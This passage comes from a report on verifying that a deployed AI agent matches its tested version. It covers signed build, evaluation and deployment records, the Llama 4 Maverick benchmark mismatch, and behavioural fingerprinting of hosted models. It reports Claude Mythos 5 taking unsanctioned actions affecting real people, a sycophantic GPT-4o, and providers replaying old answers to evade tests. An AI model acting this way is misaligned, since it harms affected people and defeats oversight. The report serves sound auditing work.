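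In step 2, the auditor relies on their own list of which key belongs to which signer. A key supplied inside a record does not prove who signed it, since a forger can supply one too. Even a genuine key is not enough if the policy requires approval from a different source. In another of Zhao's emails, a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window and the agent logs the click. However, the policy requires approval from the firm's authorisation server, whose complete log contains none. The email therefore violates the policy, even though nobody forged the confirmation.

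A thief who steals a signing key can also backdate a record to before the theft. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental protocol for evidence about an agent's individual decisions. Under this protocol, a record no longer counts as authenticated once the verifier has revoked the signer's key, whatever date the signer wrote on it. Older records signed with that key could be accepted only if an independent source, such as a transparency log, showed when they were signed.

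An auditor should verify a record before using any digest it contains. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a hub that follows a similar order. The hub lets an agent deploy software only after independent services have signed statements about the tests, the code review and the security scan. It checks the signatures, then whether the statements belong to this request, then whether they have expired, and then whether any are missing. It uses the contents of the statements only after these checks.

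A check that did not run must not count as a pass. Joel Hillier of Certisyn independently wrote a verifier for AIREP, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, the expected results listed the signature check as a pass, but Hillier's verifier had stopped at a revoked key and reported the check as "not evaluated". The AIREP project concluded that the expected result was wrong.

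Step 3 works only if all three records contain the manifest digest. A build record usually identifies the container image, so the company should list the manifest as a second subject of the same signed statement. Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to work out which records belong together. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, estimate this effort for ProofWeave, their prototype store of evidence about agents. With 101 records of actions and 101 records of the controls on those actions, the auditor has 10,201 possible pairs to consider, which a shared identifier reduces to one. These figures are calculated rather than measured.

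The time check in step 5 can also reveal problems other than a stale record. If a test finished before anyone had built the version it supposedly covers, at least one record is wrong. If the agent went into service before its test ended, the records may be consistent after the test, but the agent ran untested until then. Even a recent deployment record leaves a gap before the next check. Salfeld-Nebgen limits this gap by giving every statement an expiry date.

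Step 6 is necessary because three equal digests do not verify any part that the manifest omits, such as the temperature setting that Su and colleagues changed without affecting their check. Zhao's rule for the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented" therefore requires matching identifiers for the model, the tool descriptions and each control, such as an approval step. A company's public documentation may not contain all of these. Zhao notes that a July 2026 draft on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so the template has no defined field for the expense agent's €200 limit.

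### Strict and relaxed matching

Let *b*, *e* and *d* be the manifest digests in the build, evaluation and deployment records. The strict rule is *b* = *e* = *d*. It is simple, and it prevents anyone from arguing that a change was too small to matter.

It is also too strict for some ordinary situations. The testers connected the expense agent to a simulated bank, while the live agent uses the real one. If the manifest includes the bank's address, *e* can never equal *d*. Harmless changes also cause mismatches, as Su and colleagues found when they reworded a prompt.

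The relaxed rule allows *e* to differ from *d* if every part that differs is on a list that the company justified in advance. Each entry should contain the part, its digests in the tested and deployed agents, and evidence that the change does not affect the evaluation result. The company should still keep *b* = *d*, since it has little reason to run something other than what it built.

The evidence could come from a short comparison of the two versions. ProofWeave offers a model. It compares similar runs of a code-auditing agent and flags any difference in findings, errors or coverage that exceeds a limit set by policy. Lupo and colleagues note that a flag does not by itself mean the agent is wrong. The absence of a flag would not prove that a change is harmless either, because the runs may not have included the cases it affects.

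Small changes can also add up. Suppose the list allows the change from prompt version 7 to version 8 and from version 8 to version 9. An agent running version 9 still does not match a test of version 7, because nobody has justified the change from 7 to 9. If the auditor compared each version only with the one before it, the deployed agent could become very different from the tested one without failing a check.

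Changes to different parts can also interact. A library update might alter the format of the dates sent to the model, and a prompt edit might tell the agent to treat receipts with different dates as different purchases. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could lead the agent to pay twice for a receipt that an employee submitted both before and after the update. A safer list of accepted differences would therefore limit how many can occur at once.

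The relaxed rule also gives the company an incentive to find reasons for whatever it has already deployed. A signed list with an entry in a transparency log lets the auditor confirm that the reasons were recorded before deployment.

### Version 7 tested, version 8 deployed

Suppose the testers finished testing the expense agent on October 1. The company built a version with a new system prompt on October 8 and deployed it on October 9. The new prompt has one extra instruction, to accept a second receipt for the same amount if the employee explains it.

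| Part | Build record | Evaluation record | Deployment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot | Same snapshot | Same snapshot |
| System prompt | Version 8 | Version 7 | Version 8 |
| Tool list | Version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Policy | Version 2 | Version 2 | Version 2 |
| Manifest digest | Begins 9e04 | Begins 51c7 | Begins 9e04 |

All three signatures are valid and were made by the right parties, so the records pass steps 1 and 2. They fail step 3 because the evaluation digest differs from the build and deployment digests, which match. In step 4 the auditor finds that the prompt is the only difference and that the change is not on the list. The test ended a week before version 8 existed, which is consistent with this finding. The verdict is "contradictory".

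The build record for version 8 is valid, so a gate that checked only build records would have admitted the agent. The record shows where version 8 came from, but not whether the testers evaluated it.

Version 8 could still be safe despite the verdict. It might make fewer duplicate payments than version 7, though the extra sentence gives some reason to worry. The company can test version 8 or return to version 7. It cannot add the change to the list now and repeat the comparison, because changes must be justified in advance.

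### When the deployed model is an alias

Suppose the company tests version 8, and all three digests match. An engineer then replaces the model's dated snapshot with an alias so that the agent gets the provider's improvements automatically. The company rebuilds and redeploys the agent. The new build and deployment records list the alias, but the evaluation record still lists the snapshot.

The digests differ again, this time only because the model names differ. In the earlier comparison, the prompt texts themselves differed, so different digests meant different prompts. But two model names may refer to the same model, so the auditor can't conclude that the model has changed.

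The auditor can't conclude that it is the same either. Zhao gives a short proof that applies here. In one possible world, the alias leads to the snapshot the testers used. In another, the provider moved the alias to a new model last night. The company's records are identical in both worlds, so any rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict in both. "Contradictory" would be wrong in the first world and "consistent" would be wrong in the second, so the only correct verdict is "undetermined".

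Ristea and Mavroudis describe the same problem with certificates. If the provider returns the dated snapshot's name with each response, the company might resolve the problem by logging that name and comparing it with the one in the evaluation record. The verdict for those requests could then become "consistent", but it would rely on the provider's word and would not cover the next request.

An alias does more harm if the testers used it too. All three manifests would then contain the same alias and have the same digest, so they would satisfy the strict rule even if the provider had changed the model between the test and the deployment. Step 6 therefore requires every entry to identify one fixed thing, and an alias produces "undetermined" even when the digests match.

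Even a hosted snapshot depends on the provider's promise not to change the model. An auditor who accepts the promise should attach it to the verdict as an assumption. In AIREP, this is a *caveat*, a warning that accompanies a result without lowering it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A well-known version mismatch similar to the expense agent's involved Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promotes the model's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", and invites readers to download Maverick. LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and it ranks models by these votes. The version readers could download was not the experimental version that received the score.

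| | Version behind the 1417 score | Version that Meta released |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Rank on LMArena | 2nd, or 5th after adjusting for style | 32nd on April 12 |

The ranks come from The Decoder (2025), and the released model's full name comes from Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers noticed that the two versions differed.

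Meta's announcement included no signed build or evaluation record for either version, so an auditor following the procedure would have set everything aside at step 1 and returned "undetermined". Meta settled the matter by acknowledging that it had used an experimental version. A company has no obvious motive to invent a mismatch that embarrasses it, so an auditor can accept such an admission on weaker evidence than a claim that everything matches.

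LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were consistently longer than usual, with more formatting and emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena told users that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. LMArena also promised to rank the released version and revise its own rules.

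The fall from 2nd to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference. The Decoder points out that leaderboard scores were often close together, so a small change could move a model many places. But a developer who chose Maverick for its ranking was still relying on the ranking of a model that Meta had not released.

The episode also shows why it helps to compare records part by part. Some people got poor results from the released model, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality to hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly. That might also have been true. With separate digests for the weights and the serving software, a user could have told a different model from a bad installation. The released weights were public, so anyone could hash them. LMArena would have needed a digest of the ranked version from Meta unless it ran the weights itself.

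Benchmarks beyond LMArena may have had the same problem. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model achieved all the scores in Meta's announcement. Every score therefore needs its own digest, because one name at the top of a table can cover several configurations.

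Even if the records had matched perfectly, selection would still have been a problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena in the month or so before the release. Votes are noisy, so the best score among 27 versions will usually be partly luck, even if the company then releases exactly that version. An evaluation record should therefore include how many other versions the company tried. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Arena replied that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. That answers the charge of favouritism, but equal access doesn't remove the luck involved in picking the best score.

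The rules are now stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a provider that wants a ranking shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can re-evaluate it. Scores from anonymous testing also stay "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) dates this practice to September 2025.

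The fresh votes are stronger evidence than the written confirmation, which comes from the party with the most to gain. But Arena lets the provider choose a system prompt for a public model during testing, so a customer who uses the same model without that prompt has the same weights but a different configuration from the one tested.

### Records that one party signed

Maverick's mismatch was discovered because the leaderboard and the download belonged to different organisations. But if the expense company signs all three records itself, it can copy one digest into each and satisfy the strict rule without forging anything, whatever the agent is running. A careless company could do the same by accident if one script filled in all three records from the same file.

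Zhao uses two possible worlds to show why cryptography cannot repair this. In one, the tested agent is running; in the other, a different agent is running, but the company's software still logs the tested agent's digest. Every signature, hash chain and log entry is valid in both. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or invented 28 events in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of the changes, while a log kept outside the agent's software revealed all of them.

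The remedy is to use records that the company doesn't write and can't alter. For the expense agent, the build platform could sign the build record, an outside laboratory could sign the evaluation record, and a trusted execution environment could sign the deployment record. The deployment record matters most, because the other two describe past events and the company could install a different agent afterward.

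One company can hold many keys, so different keys do not prove different signers. AIREP treats a witness as independent only if the verifier has accepted the two signers as distinct, their keys differ, and the verifier's policy explicitly recognises the witness as independent. This is partly a judgement about organisations, because a laboratory that depends on the expense company for most of its income might hesitate to report a failure even though it has its own key. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies a similar separation inside an organisation by assigning different roles for operating the agent, producing evidence, auditing and management's response.

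Even an independent signer can give different people conflicting records, so recipients still need a public log or some other way to compare them. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) warns against treating append-only storage as proof of consistency, and proposes test cases that include colluding signers and conflicting views given to different recipients. Abak concedes that an AIREP witness could also sign conflicting histories.

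### What a gate does about a missing attestation

An auditor can report "undetermined" and stop there, but a *gate*, the software that controls whether an agent may go into service or take an action, must still set what the agent may do in the meantime.

Rossoctl, the agent manager that Red Hat develops, lets a team start in audit mode, which logs failed signature checks but blocks nothing. Once the team turns on enforcement, Rossoctl blocks an agent card with an invalid signature, but a card with no signature still becomes active. Red Hat's reasoning is that an unsigned card usually belongs to a team that hasn't started signing yet, and blocking all such cards would break working systems.

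Red Hat designed the signatures partly to stop someone who can edit stored cards, but that person can get around the check by deleting the signature. Rossoctl would block an altered card with a bad signature but admit the same card with none. It does display which cards have provenance, so an alert administrator might notice. A safer rule would be to record which agents have already presented a signed card and refuse unsigned cards from them, which would still let teams migrate gradually.

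Tan and colleagues quarantine the item instead. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public library, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate holds the file and records what is missing and how to fix it, such as by repackaging the model in a safer format. If the team has a sandbox, it can load the file there, and the gate blocks the file if it behaves suspiciously, such as by making an unexpected network connection.

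Quarantine takes staff time because a person has to deal with each case. An attacker could exploit this by submitting many incomplete but harmless files, hoping that tired reviewers will start approving everything. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often reviewers grant exceptions and how many quarantine notices contain useful advice. The exception rate may be the more useful measure, because a quarantine that staff routinely override only delays admission.

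Salfeld-Nebgen's hub rejects the request if any required statement is missing, so an attacker gains nothing by deleting a signature. But an attacker who can't forge a statement can still block every action that needs it by taking the service that issues it offline. An ordinary outage has the same effect. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several statements for each action takes time, and recommends the method only for high-stakes actions.

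AIREP reports the result of each check as one of five states and leaves any decision about the agent to others.

| State | Meaning | Example for one payment |
|---|---|---|
| SATISFIED | The check passed | The authorised payment and the executed payment have the same digest |
| FAILURE | The check failed, or a record reports a failure | The two digests differ |
| MISSING | A necessary record is absent | No record shows whether the payment went out |
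| NOT_EVALUATED | An earlier problem prevented the check | The authorisation record is invalid, so there is nothing to compare |
| INDETERMINATE | The evidence does not settle the matter | One record shows a payment, another shows a blocked payment, and the order is unclear |

The overall result is FAILURE if any check failed, INCOMPLETE if none failed but some did not pass, and SATISFIED only if all passed. The individual results remain visible, so a reader can tell a lost record from a conflict between two records, which call for different investigations. The report is useful only if somebody acts on it. If most results are INCOMPLETE, staff may ignore them, as they might ignore harmless manifest alarms. A company would also have to adapt AIREP's five states to compare build, evaluation and deployment records, because AIREP is built for individual decisions at runtime.

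Any rule that treats a missing record more leniently than a damaging one gives companies a reason to withhold damaging records. Withholding one can turn FAILURE into INCOMPLETE under AIREP, or a block into a delay under quarantine. Only rejecting missing records outright removes this advantage, but it also stops honest companies whenever a server is down.

The expense company could limit the disruption by restricting the agent instead of shutting it down. If a required record were missing, the agent would still read receipts and check them against the rules, but it would refer every payment to a manager. The restricted agent has different permissions and therefore its own manifest digest, so the company should build and test it before it is needed.

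## Testing a running agent from outside

The expense company cannot hash its hosted model's weights, and the provider may never offer an attestation. But the company can use *behavioural fingerprinting*, which needs no help from the provider. It stores the model's answers to some fixed prompts while its testers evaluate the agent, sends the same prompts again later, and checks whether the new answers could plausibly have come from the same system.

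Testing from outside can also catch changes that the provider has missed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet nobody detected them for weeks. A digest of the weights would not have exposed them, because the faults were in the servers running the model.

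Different answers can raise three separate questions:

- Is this a different model from the one the provider names?
- Is it the same model, but changed since the evaluation?
- Does the change make the agent less safe?

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that methods for telling models apart usually average out the variation within each model. Someone looking for a silent update needs to see that variation, so these methods may work poorly for that purpose.

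### Which model is answering?

Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4.

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap for security testing, because an attacker who knows which model an application runs can tailor an attack to that model. The tool sends the application up to eight chosen questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. LLMmap recognised 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when the application used an unknown system prompt or document search.

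LLMmap tolerates different prompts, so it is poor at detecting silent updates such as the expense agent's move from prompt version 7 to version 8. It also works poorly on closely related models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to match modified models to the models they came from, the kind of question that Composer 2 raised. LLMmap's first choice was right for 5 of 22 models.

### Comparing two sets of answers

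*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service with a trusted reference, such as a copy of an open model that the tester runs. For a closed model, the reference can be the service's own earlier answers. The null hypothesis is that both sources give the same distribution of answers to the chosen prompts.

The tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their text agrees. The test statistic is then:

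average agreement within the reference + average agreement within the service − 2 × average agreement between them

If the null hypothesis is true, the test statistic should be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

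Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The median chance of detecting a quantized version or a watermarked one (whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern) was 77.4%. The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. But detection varied greatly between models. For 8-bit quantization, the chance of detection was 100% with Llama-3.1 70B and only 8% with Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate.

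In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model), and 11 differed from the weights Meta released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

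A newer method works on current models and costs even less. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates from 250 requests per audit. They estimated the price for four models, at between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

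### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

An occasional audit for $1 is affordable, but providers can update models silently, so checks need to be frequent. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimate that running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for their own method. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities carry far more information than the token itself, and the method could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities.

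B3IT, a 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the model's output text. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose the most likely next token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called *border inputs*, two tokens are tied as the most likely, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model produces the same first token every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends many random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token.

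The expense company could use one border input as follows:

1. **Null hypothesis.** The set of tied answers is the same now as it was during the evaluation.
2. **Baseline.** During the evaluation, the company collects 50 answers. Suppose 27 are "The" and 23 are "It".
3. **New sample.** A month later, it collects 10 answers.
4. **Statistic and decision.** It lists the different answers in each sample. If an answer appears in one list but not the other, it rejects the null hypothesis.

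If the new sample contains six "The" and four "It", the lists match and there is no alarm. If all ten answers are "The", the company concludes that something has changed.

A false alarm happens when an unchanged model fails, by luck, to give one of its tied answers. If *k* tied answers are equally likely, the baseline has *n*₁ answers and the new sample has *n*₂, the probability of a false alarm is at most:

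*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

Here *k* = 2, *n*₁ = 50 and *n*₂ = 10. The first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. With only three new answers, the second term would be 25%. At 0.2%, an hourly test would raise about 17 false alarms a year. Collecting 20 new answers each time would cut that to about one every 60 years.

A broken tie is easy to catch because the baseline almost certainly contains both answers. The test can still miss a change that leaves this tie intact, so using several prompts is better. Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts, collect three new answers to each, and average the differences in how often each answer appears.

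Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would get 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to a temperature of 0, reached 0.61 in the same price range and 0.88 for $67. However, B3IT only works where border inputs can be found, and Chauvin and colleagues found them on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

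### What the monitoring found

In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed because the weights are public. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

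B3IT found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Ristea and Mavroudis later collected dozens of different `system_fingerprint` codes from each of OpenAI's dated snapshots. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that many backend changes barely affect the model's answers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that so much backend variation would defeat methods that treat a service's answers as a direct stand-in for its model. The 2025 result is some evidence against this, although Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold for reporting changes and may have missed small ones.

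### Why ordinary serving causes false alarms

Identical requests to an unchanged model can get different answers. One reason is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how numbers are rounded. Another is that the next request may go to a different type of chip. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to hosted copies of two open models and to their own copies, with randomness switched off. The outputs never matched exactly.

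This variation can break a test's assumptions. The 0.2% figure for the border input holds only if the two answers are equally likely and the draws are independent. If heavier traffic led the unchanged model to answer "The" 90% of the time, it would give ten identical answers in a row 35% of the time.

A test can also correctly detect a change that the customer doesn't care about. Gao and colleagues found that the standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but that the hosts they tested had left it out. By October 2024 Together AI had started to include the date. This changes the input to every request, so a sensitive test might flag it even though the weights are the same. Miao and colleagues found that small configuration changes could make their test reject an unchanged model, and that some models were much more sensitive than others.

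The company can reduce these alarms by collecting its baseline at different hours over several days, so that it includes ordinary variation. It can also wait to see whether a difference lasts. In the B3IT monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. But a four-day rule would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on a Friday and began withdrawing the following Monday. For an agent that sends money, investigating a short-lived difference would be safer than waiting.

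### Does the change matter for safety?

None of these tests measures whether an agent has become more dangerous. The closest evidence is about coding ability. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services with the gap in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both services failed nearly every problem but gave different wrong answers.

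A detected change is more relevant to a safety evaluation when the test prompts resemble those in the evaluation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, with prompts that included two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Even with these prompts, the test shows only that the answers differ, and the new answers could be more cautious. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model.

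After an alarm, the company therefore has to repeat its safety tests. A few dozen one-word answers can show that a model has changed, but thousands of simulated payments may not be enough to show whether it has become worse at avoiding duplicates. For example, the expense agent made 3 duplicate payments in its original 1,000 attempts. If it made 10 in a second 1,000, the increase could still be due to chance. Assuming the attempts are independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if its error rate had not changed.

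### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that knows the test prompts can keep the old model running just to answer them, or store its old answers and replay them, while giving every other customer the new model. No analysis of the test answers can detect this, because they match the old ones. B3IT's random fragments would be particularly easy to recognise, since few ordinary customers send them.

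Chauvin and colleagues respond that storing answers on a large scale would take too much memory, and that customers might discover inconsistencies elsewhere, which would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These risks and limits make large-scale cheating less attractive, but a provider would need to recognise only a few well-known prompts to cheat.

Providers can also hide a substitution without recognising which requests are tests. Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent some of its requests to a compressed version of a large Llama model. When the share was 20%, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell compressed models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

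Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of prompts. Anyone can use the public set to repeat the check, while the tester keeps the other set private and replaces it regularly. If the public answers stay the same and the private ones change, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The tester must also make the private requests look like normal traffic by varying the accounts and locations they come from. A company should check its contract before doing this, since some providers restrict benchmarking.

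Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, and they might suspect the tester of choosing the prompts afterwards to embarrass a provider. They could check that the prompts were chosen in advance if the tester published a cryptographic hash of them before the test and revealed the prompts after retiring them.

For open models, the tester can avoid sending the same prompt repeatedly. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the tester's own copy of the model. The tester checks where the service's tokens rank among the probabilities the copy assigns. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The expense company can't use this test because it has no copy of its provider's model.

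### From models to whole agents

These studies test models and the services that host them, not complete agents with tools. LLMmap comes closest because it handles applications that search documents, but it is designed to identify the model despite the application around it. Miao and colleagues state that their test cannot tell whether a difference comes from a substituted model or an added tool. Some audits examine other parts of a service. For example, *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) concerns how much reasoning effort a customer receives, and cites a study of relays that covers tool permissions.

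In principle, an auditor could test the expense agent the way one tests a model. The auditor would submit a fixed set of receipts, record whether the agent paid, refused or referred each one, and compare the proportions with those from the original evaluation. Comparing actions instead of wording would avoid false alarms from harmless changes in phrasing.

Memory makes the tests above harder because they assume that one answer does not affect the next. The expense agent might remember the first copy of a test receipt and treat the second as a duplicate. The auditor would need to reset the memory before each attempt, which requires the company's help. The company would also have to connect the agent to a simulated bank, so the auditor would no longer be testing exactly the agent in service. If the proportions did change, the auditor would not know whether the cause was the model, the prompt,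 a tool or the memory. Testing the hosted model separately would help to narrow down the cause.

### Outside tests compared with attestation

Runtime attestation checks what a machine has loaded, whereas outside tests check how a service responds.

| | Outside tests | Runtime attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Answer requests as usual | Run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and share the evidence |
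| Main assumption | The provider treats test requests like any others | The hardware is sound and the provider set it up correctly |
| Typical cost | About $0.52 a year per endpoint for hourly B3IT checks on cheap models | Suitable hardware, engineering work and some lost speed |
| What it detects | Changes that affect answers to the test prompts | Any change to the measured files, even a harmless one |
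| What it misses | Rare behaviours, and updates tuned to pass the test | Changes outside the measurement, such as new software behind a remote tool |

Running a model in a TEE may slow it only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip with and without a TEE. The TEE cut output by about 15% for a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. This overhead is far lower than that of the audit prototype that ran on ordinary processors, although the test does not show the overhead for a model that needs many chips. Persuading providers to offer attestation is probably a bigger obstacle than the loss of speed.

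Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation where a provider has a reason to conceal changes, as in a regulatory audit, and outside tests for research and continuous monitoring. The expense company can start with outside tests because it needs no permission to set them up beyond what its contract requires. A clean result gives some support to the provider's promise that the snapshot has not changed. If an alarm persists, an auditor who had accepted that promise should change the verdict from "consistent" to "undetermined" and ask the provider what happened. A verdict of "contradictory" would be too strong, because the alarm might come from a new batch of servers running the same weights.

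## What matching records show about safety

Suppose the auditor's verdict on the expense agent is "consistent", and every record behind it is complete and true. That includes the record of the test environment, unlike in the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic wrongly believed to be offline. Then the agent paying expenses today is the one the testers examined, and their results are about it.

The company can conclude that the agent is safe only if the tests also reliably predict how it behaves in real use, and the digests provide no evidence of that. Ristea and Mavroudis deliberately exclude this question from their threat model.

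When an agent's build, deployment and evaluation records match, bad evaluation results apply to the deployed agent as well as good ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Claude Fable 5. The result applies directly to Mythos 5 in that set-up. It is a good reason to test a model with the safeguards on, but does not establish that model's failure rate.

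### One version in one configuration

Buyers of security products have relied on claims this narrow for decades. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating IT products such as firewalls and operating systems. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the process from a former evaluator's point of view. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which states its security claims and the parts of the product they cover. An accredited laboratory sets up the product following the manufacturer's instructions and tests it against those claims. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate.

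The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that the certificate no longer applies if the product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1. According to Red Hat's *What is a Common Criteria Compliant System?*, a system can count as compliant if it matches an evaluated and certified configuration. The expense agent's auditor applies much the same test when comparing digests.

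An older certificate from NIAP, which runs the US scheme, includes a disclaimer that it is "not an endorsement of the IT product". Patel adds that a certificate does not mean the product has no vulnerabilities. It also covers only what is inside the boundary in the security target, so a product can be certified even if nobody examined its most popular features. If a manufacturer leaves a function such as checking passwords to another system on the customer's network, the laboratory assumes that the function works instead of testing it. The expense agent's testers would do the same if they relied on the bank to reject payments to closed accounts.

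Some national schemes grade evaluations on seven levels. Common Criteria India cautions that a higher level does not necessarily mean better security, only more extensive verification. Patel cites ROCA, a cryptographic flaw that researchers found in chips certified at high levels. Other researchers defeated a certified PIN entry device using little more than a paperclip, which they attached to the wiring inside through a hole they had made in the case. The certified products themselves were vulnerable, so these attacks could work even when the correct version was shipped.

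Insisting on a match can keep a product unsafe. When a manufacturer releases a security patch for a certified product, customers can install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. A certificate can be extended to an updated product, but Patel says the procedures move more slowly than attackers. The expense company would face the same choice if it found that a certain receipt layout made the agent pay ten times the correct amount. Adding a line to the prompt might fix the fault, but the prompt would no longer match the one that was tested. The company should probably send every payment to a manager until the testers have examined the new prompt.

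### No failures in 500 runs

Even a valid test leaves room for many failures. Suppose the testers run the expense agent on 500 claims and it never pays the wrong person. If its true chance of doing so on any one claim is *p*, the chance of 500 correct runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^500. This chance falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% when:

(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

An agent with a failure rate above about 0.6% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This 0.6% figure is called the *95% upper bound*, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

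At an error rate of 0.6% per claim, the agent would send about 6,000 of every million payments to the wrong person. It can pay up to €200 without a manager's approval, so those payments could cost the company as much as €1.2 million.

The actual failure rate could be below the bound, or even zero. But an agent that misdirected one payment in a thousand would have a 61% chance of passing all 500 runs, and would then misdirect about 1,000 of every million payments it handled.

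| Clean runs | 95% upper bound per run | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | About 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | About 600 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | About 60 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 1 |

Several conditions have to hold before the 0.6% bound can apply to real use, even if the configuration is identical:

- **The runs are independent.** If the testers used 100 claims five times each, and the agent always treats the same claim in the same way, they have only 100 separate results. The bound rises to about 3%.
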